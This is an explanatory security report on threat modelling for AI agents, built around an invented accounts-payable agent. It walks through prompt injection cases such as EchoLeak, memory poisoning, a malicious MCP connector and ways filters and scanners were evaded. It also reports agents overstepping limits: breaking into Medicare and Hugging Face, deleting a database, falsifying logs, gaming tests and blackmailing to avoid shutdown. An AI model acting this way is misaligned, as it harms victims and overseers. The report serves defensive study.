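Security teams have to rank a long list of threats before they can act on it. They commonly rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) raises that score according to what the agent can do. The reasoning is that the same database flaw is worse in an agent that can read the stolen data and email it to a competitor than in a passive reporting tool. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026.

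The calculation has two steps:

AARS = (10 − CVSS base score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS base score + AARS) × mitigation factor

AARS, the Agentic AI Risk Score, is the amount added because the system is an agent. The first bracket is the gap between the ordinary severity and the maximum of 10. An assessor scores ten characteristics at 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds them up to get the factor sum, which determines how much of that gap the agent's abilities fill.

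For the invented flow, the scores could look like this:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0 | The clerk must approve every payment and bank change |
| Tools | 0.5 | The agent can read and write, but only in a few systems |
| Natural language | 1 | Text directly drives its use of tools |
| Context | 0.5 | It uses a narrow set of business records |
| Non-determinism | 0.5 | Its output varies, but the payment system limits the effects |
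| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs show its actions but not the reasons for them |
| Persistence | 1 | Its notes last from one session to the next |
| Identity | 0.5 | It uses its own account for most tools and a manager's token for payments |
| Multi-agent interaction | 0.5 | It relies on one other agent |
| Self-modification | 0 | It cannot change its own instructions or tools |

The factor sum is 5. AIVSS requires a base score from CVSS 4.0, and nobody has published one for this threat, so the example assumes 6.0. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the weakness, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if it is only theoretical. OWASP's default is 0.97, partly because attackers can write many attacks on agents in ordinary language. The added risk is 4 × 0.5 × 0.97, or 1.94.

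The mitigation factor is 1.00 for absent or weak safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, validated ones. The clerk's approval is a safeguard, but nobody has tested it against a realistic fraud, so 0.83 seems right. The score is (6.0 + 1.94) × 0.83, which rounds to 6.6. OWASP calls scores from 4.0 to 6.9 medium, from 7.0 to 8.9 high and from 9.0 up critical.

### How far the score can be defended

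Two careful assessors could disagree about whether this threat is medium or high, because small changes in judgement can move it into the high band. Raising the assumed base score from 6.0 to 7.0 gives a result of 7.0. OWASP tells assessors to assume weak safeguards unless they can demonstrate effective, validated ones. An assessor who applied that default strictly would use 1.00 instead of 0.83 for safeguards and get 7.9.

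The score hardly reflects how carefully the clerk checks invoices. Autonomy scores 0 when a human is always in the loop, even if that person approves every invoice unread. If the assessor treats an inattentive clerk as no safeguard, autonomy rises to 1 and the mitigation factor to 1.00, which raises the score from 6.6 to 8.3 with no change to the software. For a threat like this, a company would learn more by testing how well the clerk checks invoices than by debating the other nine factors.

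The weights also lack an empirical basis. All ten characteristics count equally, although OWASP says some have a high impact on particular risks, such as autonomy, tools and natural language on tool misuse. Strong safeguards multiply a flaw's score by 0.67, so even a 10 falls to 6.7 and can never be rated high, however much damage the flaw could do if the safeguards failed. OWASP describes the 0.67 as a provisional value that the scoring system's designers agreed on while awaiting data from real deployments.

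AIVSS does not measure how often something will happen. Its threat multiplier reflects whether a working attack exists, not how many outsiders will try it on this company next year. The formula also leaves out the size of the payment and the chance of recovering the money. OWASP warns against averaging scores or ranking threats by decimals within a band, because the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same difference in harm as the step from 9 to 10. Yet it treats a difference such as 6.8 against 7.2 as meaningful because the two scores fall in different bands. This is hard to accept when the base score is a guess and the example crosses the boundary between those bands so easily.

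The scores are easier to defend when used to sort many findings within one company, if the same people score every finding and record their reasons. Those people can report a range, here from 6.6 to 8.3, with the assumptions behind each end. The breakdown of a score is often more useful than the total. When most of a score comes from the agent's abilities, OWASP advises restricting the agent instead of concentrating on the underlying flaw. OWASP is also developing a decision-tree method to use alongside the scores.

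For some decisions, a company only needs to know whether a threat's likelihood is above a certain level. Suppose, using invented figures, that a phone call to confirm new bank details costs £5 of the clerk's time, and that acting on a fraudulent request loses the company £4,200. If the call reliably exposes fraud, it pays for itself when more than one request in 840 is fraudulent. The finance manager may be confident that the rate is higher than that without knowing exactly what it is.

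### Evidence that the frameworks work

A good test would give several teams the same system, assign them different frameworks and count the real weaknesses each found. The published evidence on ASTRIDE and on the wider catalogue of threats is much weaker than such a test would provide.

Bandara and colleagues combined their extended category list with AI models that read system diagrams and propose threats. They trained the models on about 1,200 diagrams that software had generated and labelled. They report how the models' error fell during training and compare a few outputs. In one sample diagram, a model found only prompt injection before training, but afterwards it also listed context poisoning and unsafe use of tools.

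This shows that the models learned to produce longer lists in the expected categories. Bandara and colleagues set aside a sixth of the diagrams for testing and call their platform accurate, but they give no accuracy figure. They also note signs of overfitting, meaning that the model performed better on its training examples than on new ones. The evaluation provides almost no evidence on whether adding the letter A helps a human team.

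*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a September 2026 survey by Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, separates threats that researchers have described from those they have tested on working agents. It reviews 66 studies and groups the threats into 32 families. For evidence of actual attacks, it selects 22 studies that tested at least one attack and published some of their materials, such as code or attack prompts.

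Those 22 studies concentrate on prompt injection, attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, poisoned memory and attacks through tools. They pay less attention to human oversight, weaknesses in governance and attacks that persist across sessions. Sixteen used a single agent, and only seven tested a defence. In the invented company's case, researchers have tested attacks like the white text and the poisoned memory much more thoroughly than the clerk's part in the fraud. Baek and colleagues caution that these gaps describe only their sample, which excluded studies without public materials.

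They also found that "attack success" can mean very different things, and they propose separating three levels. In the invented flow, the attacker has compromised the model if the white text leads it to write that the account is confirmed. If the agent then proposes the change, the attacker has compromised the agent. The attack affects the system only when the supplier's record changes or the money is sent. An experiment that stops at the agent's proposal cannot show how many false payments a clerk would have approved.

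A team can apply this distinction in its own threat model by adding a column for evidence. For each threat, the team records whether someone has only described it, researchers have carried it out on a similar agent, or the team has tried it on its own agent. Readers can then judge how much confidence to put in each threat's score, but "described only" is not a reason to delete a threat.

### Adapting old frameworks or adopting new ones

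The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to extend their ordinary security practice to agents, which face many of the same attacks as other software. If AI security has a separate process, staff may overlook problems that involve both AI and ordinary security, such as a stolen access token that gives an intruder control of an agent. A company that already uses STRIDE also has people who know how to run threat-modelling sessions and a place to record the results.

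Huang argues for a new framework because older ones do not direct attention to autonomous behaviour, manipulated training data or the ways agents influence one another. STRIDE's categories are broad enough to cover many of these threats once someone has thought of them. That only partly answers Huang's argument, because people use a framework mainly to help them think of threats. The argument is strongest for groups of agents, whose interactions may cause harm even when each agent works as intended.

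The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using OWASP's material and MITRE ATLAS as sources of threats within an existing security process, and Huang describes MAESTRO as an expansion of STRIDE and similar methods. The evidence does not show which approach finds more threats. Sotiropoulos and colleagues note that Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and NVIDIA refer to OWASP's agent guidance, which shows that the guidance has become a common vocabulary but not that teams using it miss fewer threats. The newer frameworks' support for one another is also not fully independent, because AIVSS draws on MAESTRO to describe an agent system, and Huang both created MAESTRO and published the announcement of AIVSS.

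### Which to use for which job

For a single agent built on a hosted model, a team that knows STRIDE should keep using it on every flow that crosses a trust boundary, then go through the Agentic Top 10. The team should write a reason beside each entry it rules out, such as "ASI05 does not apply because the agent cannot run code", so that someone can recheck that assumption when a developer adds a new tool.

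MAESTRO is worth the extra time when a company runs several agents that pass work to one another, or hosts its own models. A company that buys access to a model can turn MAESTRO's layer 1 list into questions for the provider. ATLAS suits people who plan test attacks or decide what to monitor, because both need to know the order of steps in an attack. The Five Eyes categories are short and free of technical detail, so they suit a policy or a review by senior managers. AIVSS is useful when there are dozens of findings to rank. For ten threats to one agent, discussing the worst outcome of each will probably rank them just as well in less time.

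Except for ASI09, these lists give a team little reason to examine what people do with the agent's output. The team can fill this gap by also asking, for each person on the diagram, what would happen if the output were false and the person believed it. The clerk would send a payment to the wrong account. The treasurer, who approves nothing and would not appear in any of the attacks above, would leave the company short of cash for a week.

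## Attacks that reach company systems through an agent

To misuse a company's agent, an attacker has to get it to read or use something, such as a sentence in an email, a false note in its memory, a doctored tool, or a message that seems to come from another agent. An attack often combines several of these. To model an attack, a defender needs to know what the attacker controls, what the agent does as a result, and why the company's existing security products may not react.

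### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls only some of the text the agent reads. They need no account or stolen password, because the agent carries out the attacker's instructions with its own access and tools.

Many security products miss attacks made through an agent because these attacks need not involve malware. *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, from the security company Trend Micro, explains that detection tools watch for new programs, new files and unusual requests to the operating system, because attackers used to need to run code. In its demonstration, someone hides an instruction in a customer support ticket. The agent reads the ticket during routine sorting and encrypts every customer's email address in a database, so that only the attacker can recover them. Nobody installs a program, and the database receives the commands from an account that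 has permission to send them.

A filter that looks for hidden instructions can help, but an attacker can keep rewriting the text until it gets through. Researchers at Salt Labs tried this on Manus, an AI agent they had connected to Gmail. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, Manus recognised their first hidden prompt and warned the owner. The researchers then disguised their instructions with different encodings until an obscure way of writing JavaScript worked. Manus decoded the text and ran the code before warning the owner. This attack no longer works, but a company that relies on such warnings should check whether they arrive before or after the agent acts.

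*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were also developing tools to attack agents in this way. That is evidence of intent, but not of how often the tools succeed.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats and adding relevant passages to the text the model receives. Outsiders cannot open a company's Copilot, but they can email the people who use it. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that one email could make Copilot send confidential data to an outsider. The flaw, which they named EchoLeak, is CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

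*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack from the perspective of the team that found it. The attacker sends a long email divided into sections on everyday subjects, such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, and repeats the same instructions in each. This makes it more likely that one section will match whatever the employee next asks Copilot about. When a section matches, Copilot adds it to the model's input alongside the company's own documents. The instructions tell the model to pick out the most sensitive information it has and include it in the web address of an image. When Copilot displays the answer, the employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

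Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and the attack got past each of them:

| Safeguard | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for prompt injection in incoming text | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing links and images |
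| A browser policy that loads images only from approved domains | A Microsoft Teams service on an approved domain fetched the attacker's address for the browser |
| References to the sources behind an answer | The email told its reader never to refer to it, for "compliance reasons" |

Ravia thinks the clearest warning sign was that an email from outside gave instructions about data beyond the email itself. He compares the attack to the confused deputy problem, in which a program with few privileges gets a more powerful program to open protected files for it. This suggests checking, for every source of text on a threat model's diagram, whether that text could influence what the agent does with more sensitive data from elsewhere.

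According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, and both published the details in June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. As far as Aim Labs knew, no setting available to a customer could have prevented the attack. A customer could still have limited the loss by restricting what each employee's account could open, because Copilot could reach nothing beyond that.

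Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft from an AI system in production. The theft took place only in tests by Aim's researchers. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw, and confirmed that it had affected no customers. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it had a reason to stress the danger, but Microsoft confirmed and repaired the flaw, which makes the technical finding hard to doubt.

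### Inherited privileges

An attacker who controls a piece of text can also use access that the agent merely inherits from the account or program it runs under.

MITRE records a test of this on Claude Code Action, which lets companies run Anthropic's Claude model on code they keep on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss software. The agent responds to comments and other posts, some of which may come from outsiders. Its developers had isolated the commands it ran and removed passwords and keys from the environment they ran in, but its tool for reading files worked outside that isolation. Researchers posted text disguised as a compliance review and asked the agent to read the settings of the program it was running in. Those settings included the key used to bill the company for Claude.

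The researchers also asked the agent to leave off the first few characters of the key. GitHub scans for keys published by accident, but it recognises them partly by how they begin, so it missed the shortened key. The researchers could easily restore the missing characters. They ran all of this in their own test setup, and MITRE records no victims.

The accounts-payable agent has a similar weakness because it uses the finance manager's access token. If a developer later added a general file-reading tool so that the agent could open unusual attachments, an outsider could email it a request for the payroll files, which the token can open. (This change, like the company, is invented.) The new tool would look harmless to a reviewer who considered it separately from the token.

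### Poisoned memory

An attacker who plants a false note in the agent's memory gets further chances to attack in later runs without sending anything more. Those runs may look harmless to an investigator because the email that started the attack is no longer part of the input.

In another case that MITRE describes, researchers hid instructions in an email in white text on a white background or in tiny letters. When ChatGPT read the connected mailbox, it saved instructions to its memory to record sensitive information from later conversations and to carry out the attacker's actions. It then collected email and contacts and sent the data out by opening a series of web addresses, each of which encoded one character of the data and its position. Because the requests came from OpenAI's servers, a company that monitored only its own network would have had no record of them.

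One of the best-documented attacks of 2026 changes the agent's standing instructions. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer tested it on OpenClaw, an agent whose code is public. They built a web page that looked like installation advice and hid markers in it like those OpenClaw uses to show where a tool's result ends and the user's next message begins. After the markers, they added text written as though the user had read the installation script and wanted the agent to run it.

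When someone asked OpenClaw to summarise the page, it ran the script. The script added a few lines to a file that OpenClaw includes in its standing instructions for every conversation. After that, even a "hello" from the user made the agent fetch a list of tasks from the researchers' server and carry them out. MITRE (2026) concludes that a single injection can turn an agent into a lasting tool for remote control. Starting a new conversation would not help the user, because the agent would still load the altered file. An investigator would have to compare the file with an earlier copy to find the added lines.

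This attack was also a demonstration, and it began when a person mistook the researchers' website for an official one. It still matters to companies because an employee who installs such an agent on a work laptop gives an attacker the same opening. The result is not isolated, since *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. One of the methods was poisoned memory.

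### Compromised tools and the Postmark connector

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. The program that provides the tools is called an MCP server, or connector. Companies often install connectors written by strangers.

An attacker who controls a connector can, for example, put instructions in the tool's description, which the model reads to find out what the tool does. In a test that MITRE records, the description contained instructions for the agent to read the user's private login keys, pass them along in an extra field each time it used the tool, and hide this from the user.

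The other way is to change the tool's code without changing its description. That happened with a connector for Postmark, a service that companies use to send email. Someone published a package called `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public library of software packages. Postmark had its own connector but, according to its security alert, had not published one on npm, so anyone could take the name.

The first 15 versions worked properly, which MITRE notes allowed the publisher to avoid the closer checks that new tools receive. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the publisher a blind copy of every email the connector sent. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025.

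The agent had no way to notice the hidden recipient. It called the tool to send an email to a customer, the tool's code added the recipient, and the tool reported that the email was on its way. A filter for prompt injection would not have helped, because there was no malicious text to find. The email logs did show an unfamiliar address on every message. The security company Koi discovered the change when its software flagged the new version's behaviour. Koi contacted the publisher, who did not reply but removed the package from npm. Copies that companies had already installed would have kept forwarding email until someone uninstalled them.

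It is much less clear how many companies this affected. Koi took a figure of 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and between 3,000 and 15,000 emails were stolen a day. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer security response team, gives a little over 1,643 downloads in total. Both figures can be right only if almost all the downloads happened within about a week. One organisation can also download a package many times, and some of the downloads were of harmless earlier versions. Koi was open about guessing, but a threat model should not present its 300 organisations as a count of victims. The Postmark connector was a real attack on users, though neither Koi nor Postmark names anyone who lost data.

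Other evidence suggests that the same thing could easily happen again. CYFIRMA, a company that sells information about security threats, reports in *Exploitation of Model Context Protocol in Agentic AI Deployments* that nine of eleven public MCP registries accepted a malicious test connector without reviewing it. It also cites a May 2026 information sheet in which the US National Security Agency warned of weak authentication, missing audit trails and insufficient approval controls in companies' use of MCP.

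The accounts-payable agent cannot send email to outsiders, so this particular connector would be of no use to it. A more relevant threat is the component that extracts text from PDF invoices. If an update to that component replaced the account number on one invoice in every hundred, the agent would process two altered invoices a day and describe both correctly according to what it had received. (These figures are invented.)

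### Forged and misleading messages between agents

When one agent relies on another, an attacker can try to control the message between them. At the invented company, an outsider could forge the "verified supplier" status that the purchasing agent sends to the accounts payable agent, but would need access to the connection between them. It would be easier to lie on the form that the purchasing agent reads, so that the agent sends a genuine message with false content. A digital signature proves which agent sent the message, so it would expose the forgery but not the lie. The threat model should therefore list the two attacks separately.

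There is little evidence on how well these attacks work, since most of the attack studies Baek and colleagues reviewed tested only one agent. A related case shows how an attack can reach further into a company when its software displays an agent's output unchecked. According to MITRE, researchers used the public chat window of Lena, Lenovo's customer service agent, to ask for product information and specify how the answer should look. Lena's answer, much of which the researchers had dictated, contained a small program that stayed in the chat history. The researchers then asked to speak to a person. When a support worker opened the conversation, Lenovo's software displayed the answer without checking it, and the program ran in the worker's browser and sent out the data that kept the worker logged in. The researchers could have used that data to enter Lenovo's support system as that worker.

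### From a supplier's email to a diverted payment

An attack path lists such steps in order and marks where each could fail. The invented example below follows the false invoice from the packaging supplier through the accounts-payable agent.

| Step | What happens | What could stop it here | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An outsider emails an invoice for £4,200 from an address one letter different from the supplier's | The mail system compares the sender with the address on file | An email from the supplier's real mailbox, if the outsider has broken into it |
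| 2 | The model receives the email, with white text claiming that accounts payable has confirmed the new account by phone | The software removes text that a person could not see | The same claim in visible text |
| 3 | The agent stores a note that the account is confirmed | The memory software rejects notes about bank details | The claim in the email, which is still in the model's input |
| 4 | The agent proposes the new bank details | The supplier database refuses changes from the agent | The same change, if an employee believes the email and types it in |
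| 5 | The agent queues the payment with a reassuring summary | The payment system adds its own warning that the account is new | Any payment that the clerk approves without reading the warning |
| 6 | The clerk approves the change and the payment | The clerk phones the supplier on a number already on file | A fraud in which the outsider has already changed that number |
| 7 | The bank pays the outsider | The payment system holds first payments to new accounts for two days | A fraud that nobody notices within the two days |

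Defences that detect only prompt injection would miss a plain email that says "we have changed banks", but the phone call and the two-day hold work with or without the white text. A company that can make only one or two changes should probably start with the call and the hold.

The attack can also continue after the clerk becomes suspicious at step 6 and rejects the payment. The false note from step 3 is still in memory, so the agent may propose the same account again when the supplier's next genuine invoice arrives, this time with no suspicious email for the clerk to find. Whoever handles the rejection therefore also has to remove the note.

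### Victims and success rates

Most of the attacks described so far are researchers' demonstrations. They show a way into company systems, often in great detail, because researchers publish their methods. Companies that have lost data have less reason to disclose it, so the small number of confirmed victims is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

Some reports fall between the two groups. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) concerns Copilot Studio and Agentforce, which companies use to build their own agents. Text entered in public forms led agents to give away data. The OECD's monitor classifies this as an incident in which harm occurred, because someone had exploited the flaws in practice. But the entry is AI-generated and does not establish whether the data belonged to real customers or to researchers testing the products. A threat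 model could cite it as proof that the attack works on these platforms, but a claim that a company had suffered a loss would need a better source.

Demonstrations also say little about how often an attack succeeds. Ravia, for example, reports that the EchoLeak email worked but not how many versions failed first. A success rate is useful only if it comes with the number of attempts the attacker had. Suppose an invented test finds that one malicious email in a hundred gets its way with the agent. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success is

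1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

for *n* attempts. That gives about 10% for ten emails, 63% for a hundred and 87% for two hundred. The accounts-payable mailbox accepts email from anyone, so an outsider could send two hundred over a few months at almost no cost.

Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure may be higher or lower. An agent that reliably rejects one email may reject two hundred copies of it, but attackers can also learn from each failure, as Salt Labs did with Manus. A company that reads a vendor's attack success rate should therefore find out how many attempts the testers had, whether they could adapt their attacks, whether the product's safeguards were on, and which of Baek and colleagues' three levels counted as success.

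### Attackers who bring their own agents

An attacker can also use AI agents for an ordinary break-in, even against a company that has no agents of its own. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that it later traced to an espionage campaign using its Claude models. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, and published its findings that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Underhill, 2025) relays the claim that AI performed up to 90% of the intrusion work.

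Other security researchers disputed how independently the AI had worked. This is hard to settle partly because the percentage depends on what one counts. If an agent runs 90 routine scans and a person makes ten decisions about whom to attack and what to steal, the AI has done 90% of the actions, but the person has directed the whole operation. Anthropic itself describes the operations as autonomous but under human supervision. It supplied the model, investigated the misuse and wrote the account, so outsiders cannot easily check the figure. The exact share matters little to a company's defenders, as long as the agents did a large part of the work.

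Agents may also help people who could not have carried out such attacks alone. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that an inexperienced attacker, who left serious gaps in his own security, breached 14 companies while AI agents did most of the work. The attacker used his own agents, so the case is not evidence about how safe companies' agents are.

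A security team may respond to an alert too late to stop an attack carried out through an agent, because an agent can work much faster than a human intruder. As an invented example, suppose analysts take up to an hour to look at an alert. In an hour, a human intruder might try five internal systems, while an agent trying one a minute would try 60. For the most dangerous actions, systems may have to block an account automatically, before anyone has looked at the alert.

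The same speed can give an attacker away, since few employees open 60 systems in an hour. An attacker can avoid this by slowing the agent down, which at least gives the analysts more time. The company's own agents also work quickly and at all hours, so a rule against faster-than-human activity would flag the accounts-payable agent every day. Knowing which systems each agent normally uses is more useful. If the accounts-payable agent's account reads 200 purchase orders at three in the morning, the agent may just be catching up, but a single request from that account for a payroll file deserves attention at any hour.

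## When the agent itself is treated as an insider threat

An agent can do harm even when nobody has tampered with it. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, sorts the risks to companies into three channels: criminals use agents to speed up their attacks, attackers take over a company's agents, and a company's legitimate agents act wrongly because of ambiguous goals, excessive autonomy or weak approvals. These categories are useful because the defences differ. Stronger logins and faster security updates help against a criminal's agent, while an agent that acts wrongly needs limited tools, testing, human approval and a way to undo its actions. Koch's preprint reviews existing evidence and adds no new data, so it does not estimate which channel causes the most harm.

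A company's own agent that acts wrongly counts as an insider threat even if the harm is accidental.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent may misread an instruction. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI describes an exercise in which a model had to break into a fictional target. The target's name happened to match a real web address, and a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the model broke into the real website.

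Sometimes an agent takes a shortcut that meets the stated goal but defeats its purpose. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a higher score by completing a task in a way its developers didn't intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to recreate a software package, but got hold of the original and submitted a copy.

An agent may also exceed its scope, like the invoice agent in OpenAI's example that tried to renew a subscription. Finally, it may misreport what it did. The model generates its summaries the same way as any other text, so a summary can list a check as successful when the tool returned an error or the agent never called it.

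The table turns these failures into threats for the accounts-payable agent. All the details are invented.

| Failure | Threat | What makes it possible | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | The agent has instructions to clear overdue invoices by Friday and queues one for £3,100 that a buyer is disputing | Buyers record disputes only as comments on the purchase order | The buyer sees a payment for goods the company is returning |
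| Shortcut | An invoice is £90 higher than its order, so the agent matches it to another order from the same supplier | The developers tuned the agent to match as many invoices as possible | The supplier's next invoice has no order left to match |
| Action beyond its scope | A supplier's website releases an invoice only to customers who accept new payment terms, and the agent opens the link that accepts them | The download tool can request any web address | The web log shows a request that was not a download |
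| Inaccurate report | The supplier database does not respond, but the summary says "bank details up to date" | No software compares the summary with the results from the tools | Staff check a sample of summaries against the database's own log |

For an ordinary threat, the team can reason from what an attacker wants. When the agent is the threat, the team can take each of the agent's goals and list the ways of meeting it that the company would object to. If the goal is to "match as many invoices as possible", the list might include matching an invoice to the wrong order, ignoring small differences and treating a duplicate invoice as a new delivery.

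Such failures can be too rare for someone who reads only the summaries to catch. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the database fails to respond for one invoice in a hundred and the agent reports success in a quarter of those cases. With 200 invoices a day, the clerk would see on average one false summary every two days, among 400 that look the same.

### The Replit deletion

One of the best-known early cases involved Replit, a company whose agent writes and runs software for customers. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, used it to build an application and posted publicly about the results. He had told the agent to make no changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but Replit's rollback function worked when he tried it.

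Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, acknowledged the deletion and said the company would separate customers' test databases from their live ones. Most of the other details come from Lemkin's account. He noticed the loss because he was working with the agent at the time, but a company that runs an agent overnight might not find out until morning.

Only an instruction in the conversation protected Lemkin's data, and the agent's account could still delete it. The agent's false statement about recovery could have done more damage than the deletion if he had believed it. For the accounts-payable agent, the threat model should record who can restore the supplier database and how they would do it without the agent's advice.

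### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. Then, in the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament.

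According to OpenAI's notification, the agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. The agent did retrieve some of the portal's non-public statistics.

Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs, but waited until 10 September to email the agency's address for tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. According to Information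 Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving agents that took unintended actions.

Kwon said OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he now thinks it is better to inform people even when the information is partial. A company that runs agents can decide in advance who will contact an outside victim and how soon.

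The case also shows a gap in Koch's three channels. An internal OpenAI agent acted wrongly, and to Services Australia it was an outside intruder, though no criminal had sent it. A threat model therefore needs to cover both harm that the company's agent does to outsiders and harm from other organisations' agents. At the invented company, if a supplier's invoice link fails, the agent might use its download tool to try other addresses on the same website and open another customer's invoices.

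### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. They got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

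Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Two of the researchers are from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

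An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team opened an incident the next day. The people leading the response did not know about the message board, and OpenAI resumed the tests after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

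Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. An OpenAI alert about unusual credential use prompted an investigation on 19 July, and investigators linked the agents to the intrusion the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

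The agents were trying to pass the test. An employee who helped write Hugging Face's technical account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Most of the agents on the board had already found the right answer by cheating. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring software would also check how they had found it, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the software did not make that check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

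Some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised but continued. Of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way, more than 90% quickly joined it. Some also falsified the records of their actions to fool the scoring software. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they had only six days on site, concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

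The conditions also differed from those in an ordinary company. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, during a test that rewarded breaking into software. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe, but Wijk and colleagues did not check its claims. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can behave this way, but poor evidence of how often a commercial agent would.

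One of the causes OpenAI lists is difficult tasks with no safe way to give up. The accounts-payable agent should be able to return an invoice as "unmatched, needs a person", and its developers should not count that as a failure. If the agent has to match every invoice, it is more likely to make a wrong match.

The falsified transcripts are a reason to keep the main log in a system the agent cannot write to. At the invented company, the payment system and the supplier database can each record what the agent did under its account. The warning signs from May are a reason to tell the clerk and the buyers where to report odd behaviour, and to have someone from the security team read those reports. A buyer who notices two invoices matched to the wrong orders may think it is only a clerical error.

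Finding the cause of an incident may be harder for a customer than it was for OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A company that rents a model has its own logs and whatever help its contract with the provider guarantees.

### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

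Before these incidents, the usual evidence for treating agents as insiders was *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments Anthropic published in June 2025. According to EM360Tech, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, including Claude, Gemini and GPT models.

In the best-known scenario, a model managed email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened in 96% of runs to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80%. Explicit instructions not to do such things lowered the rate, but not to zero.

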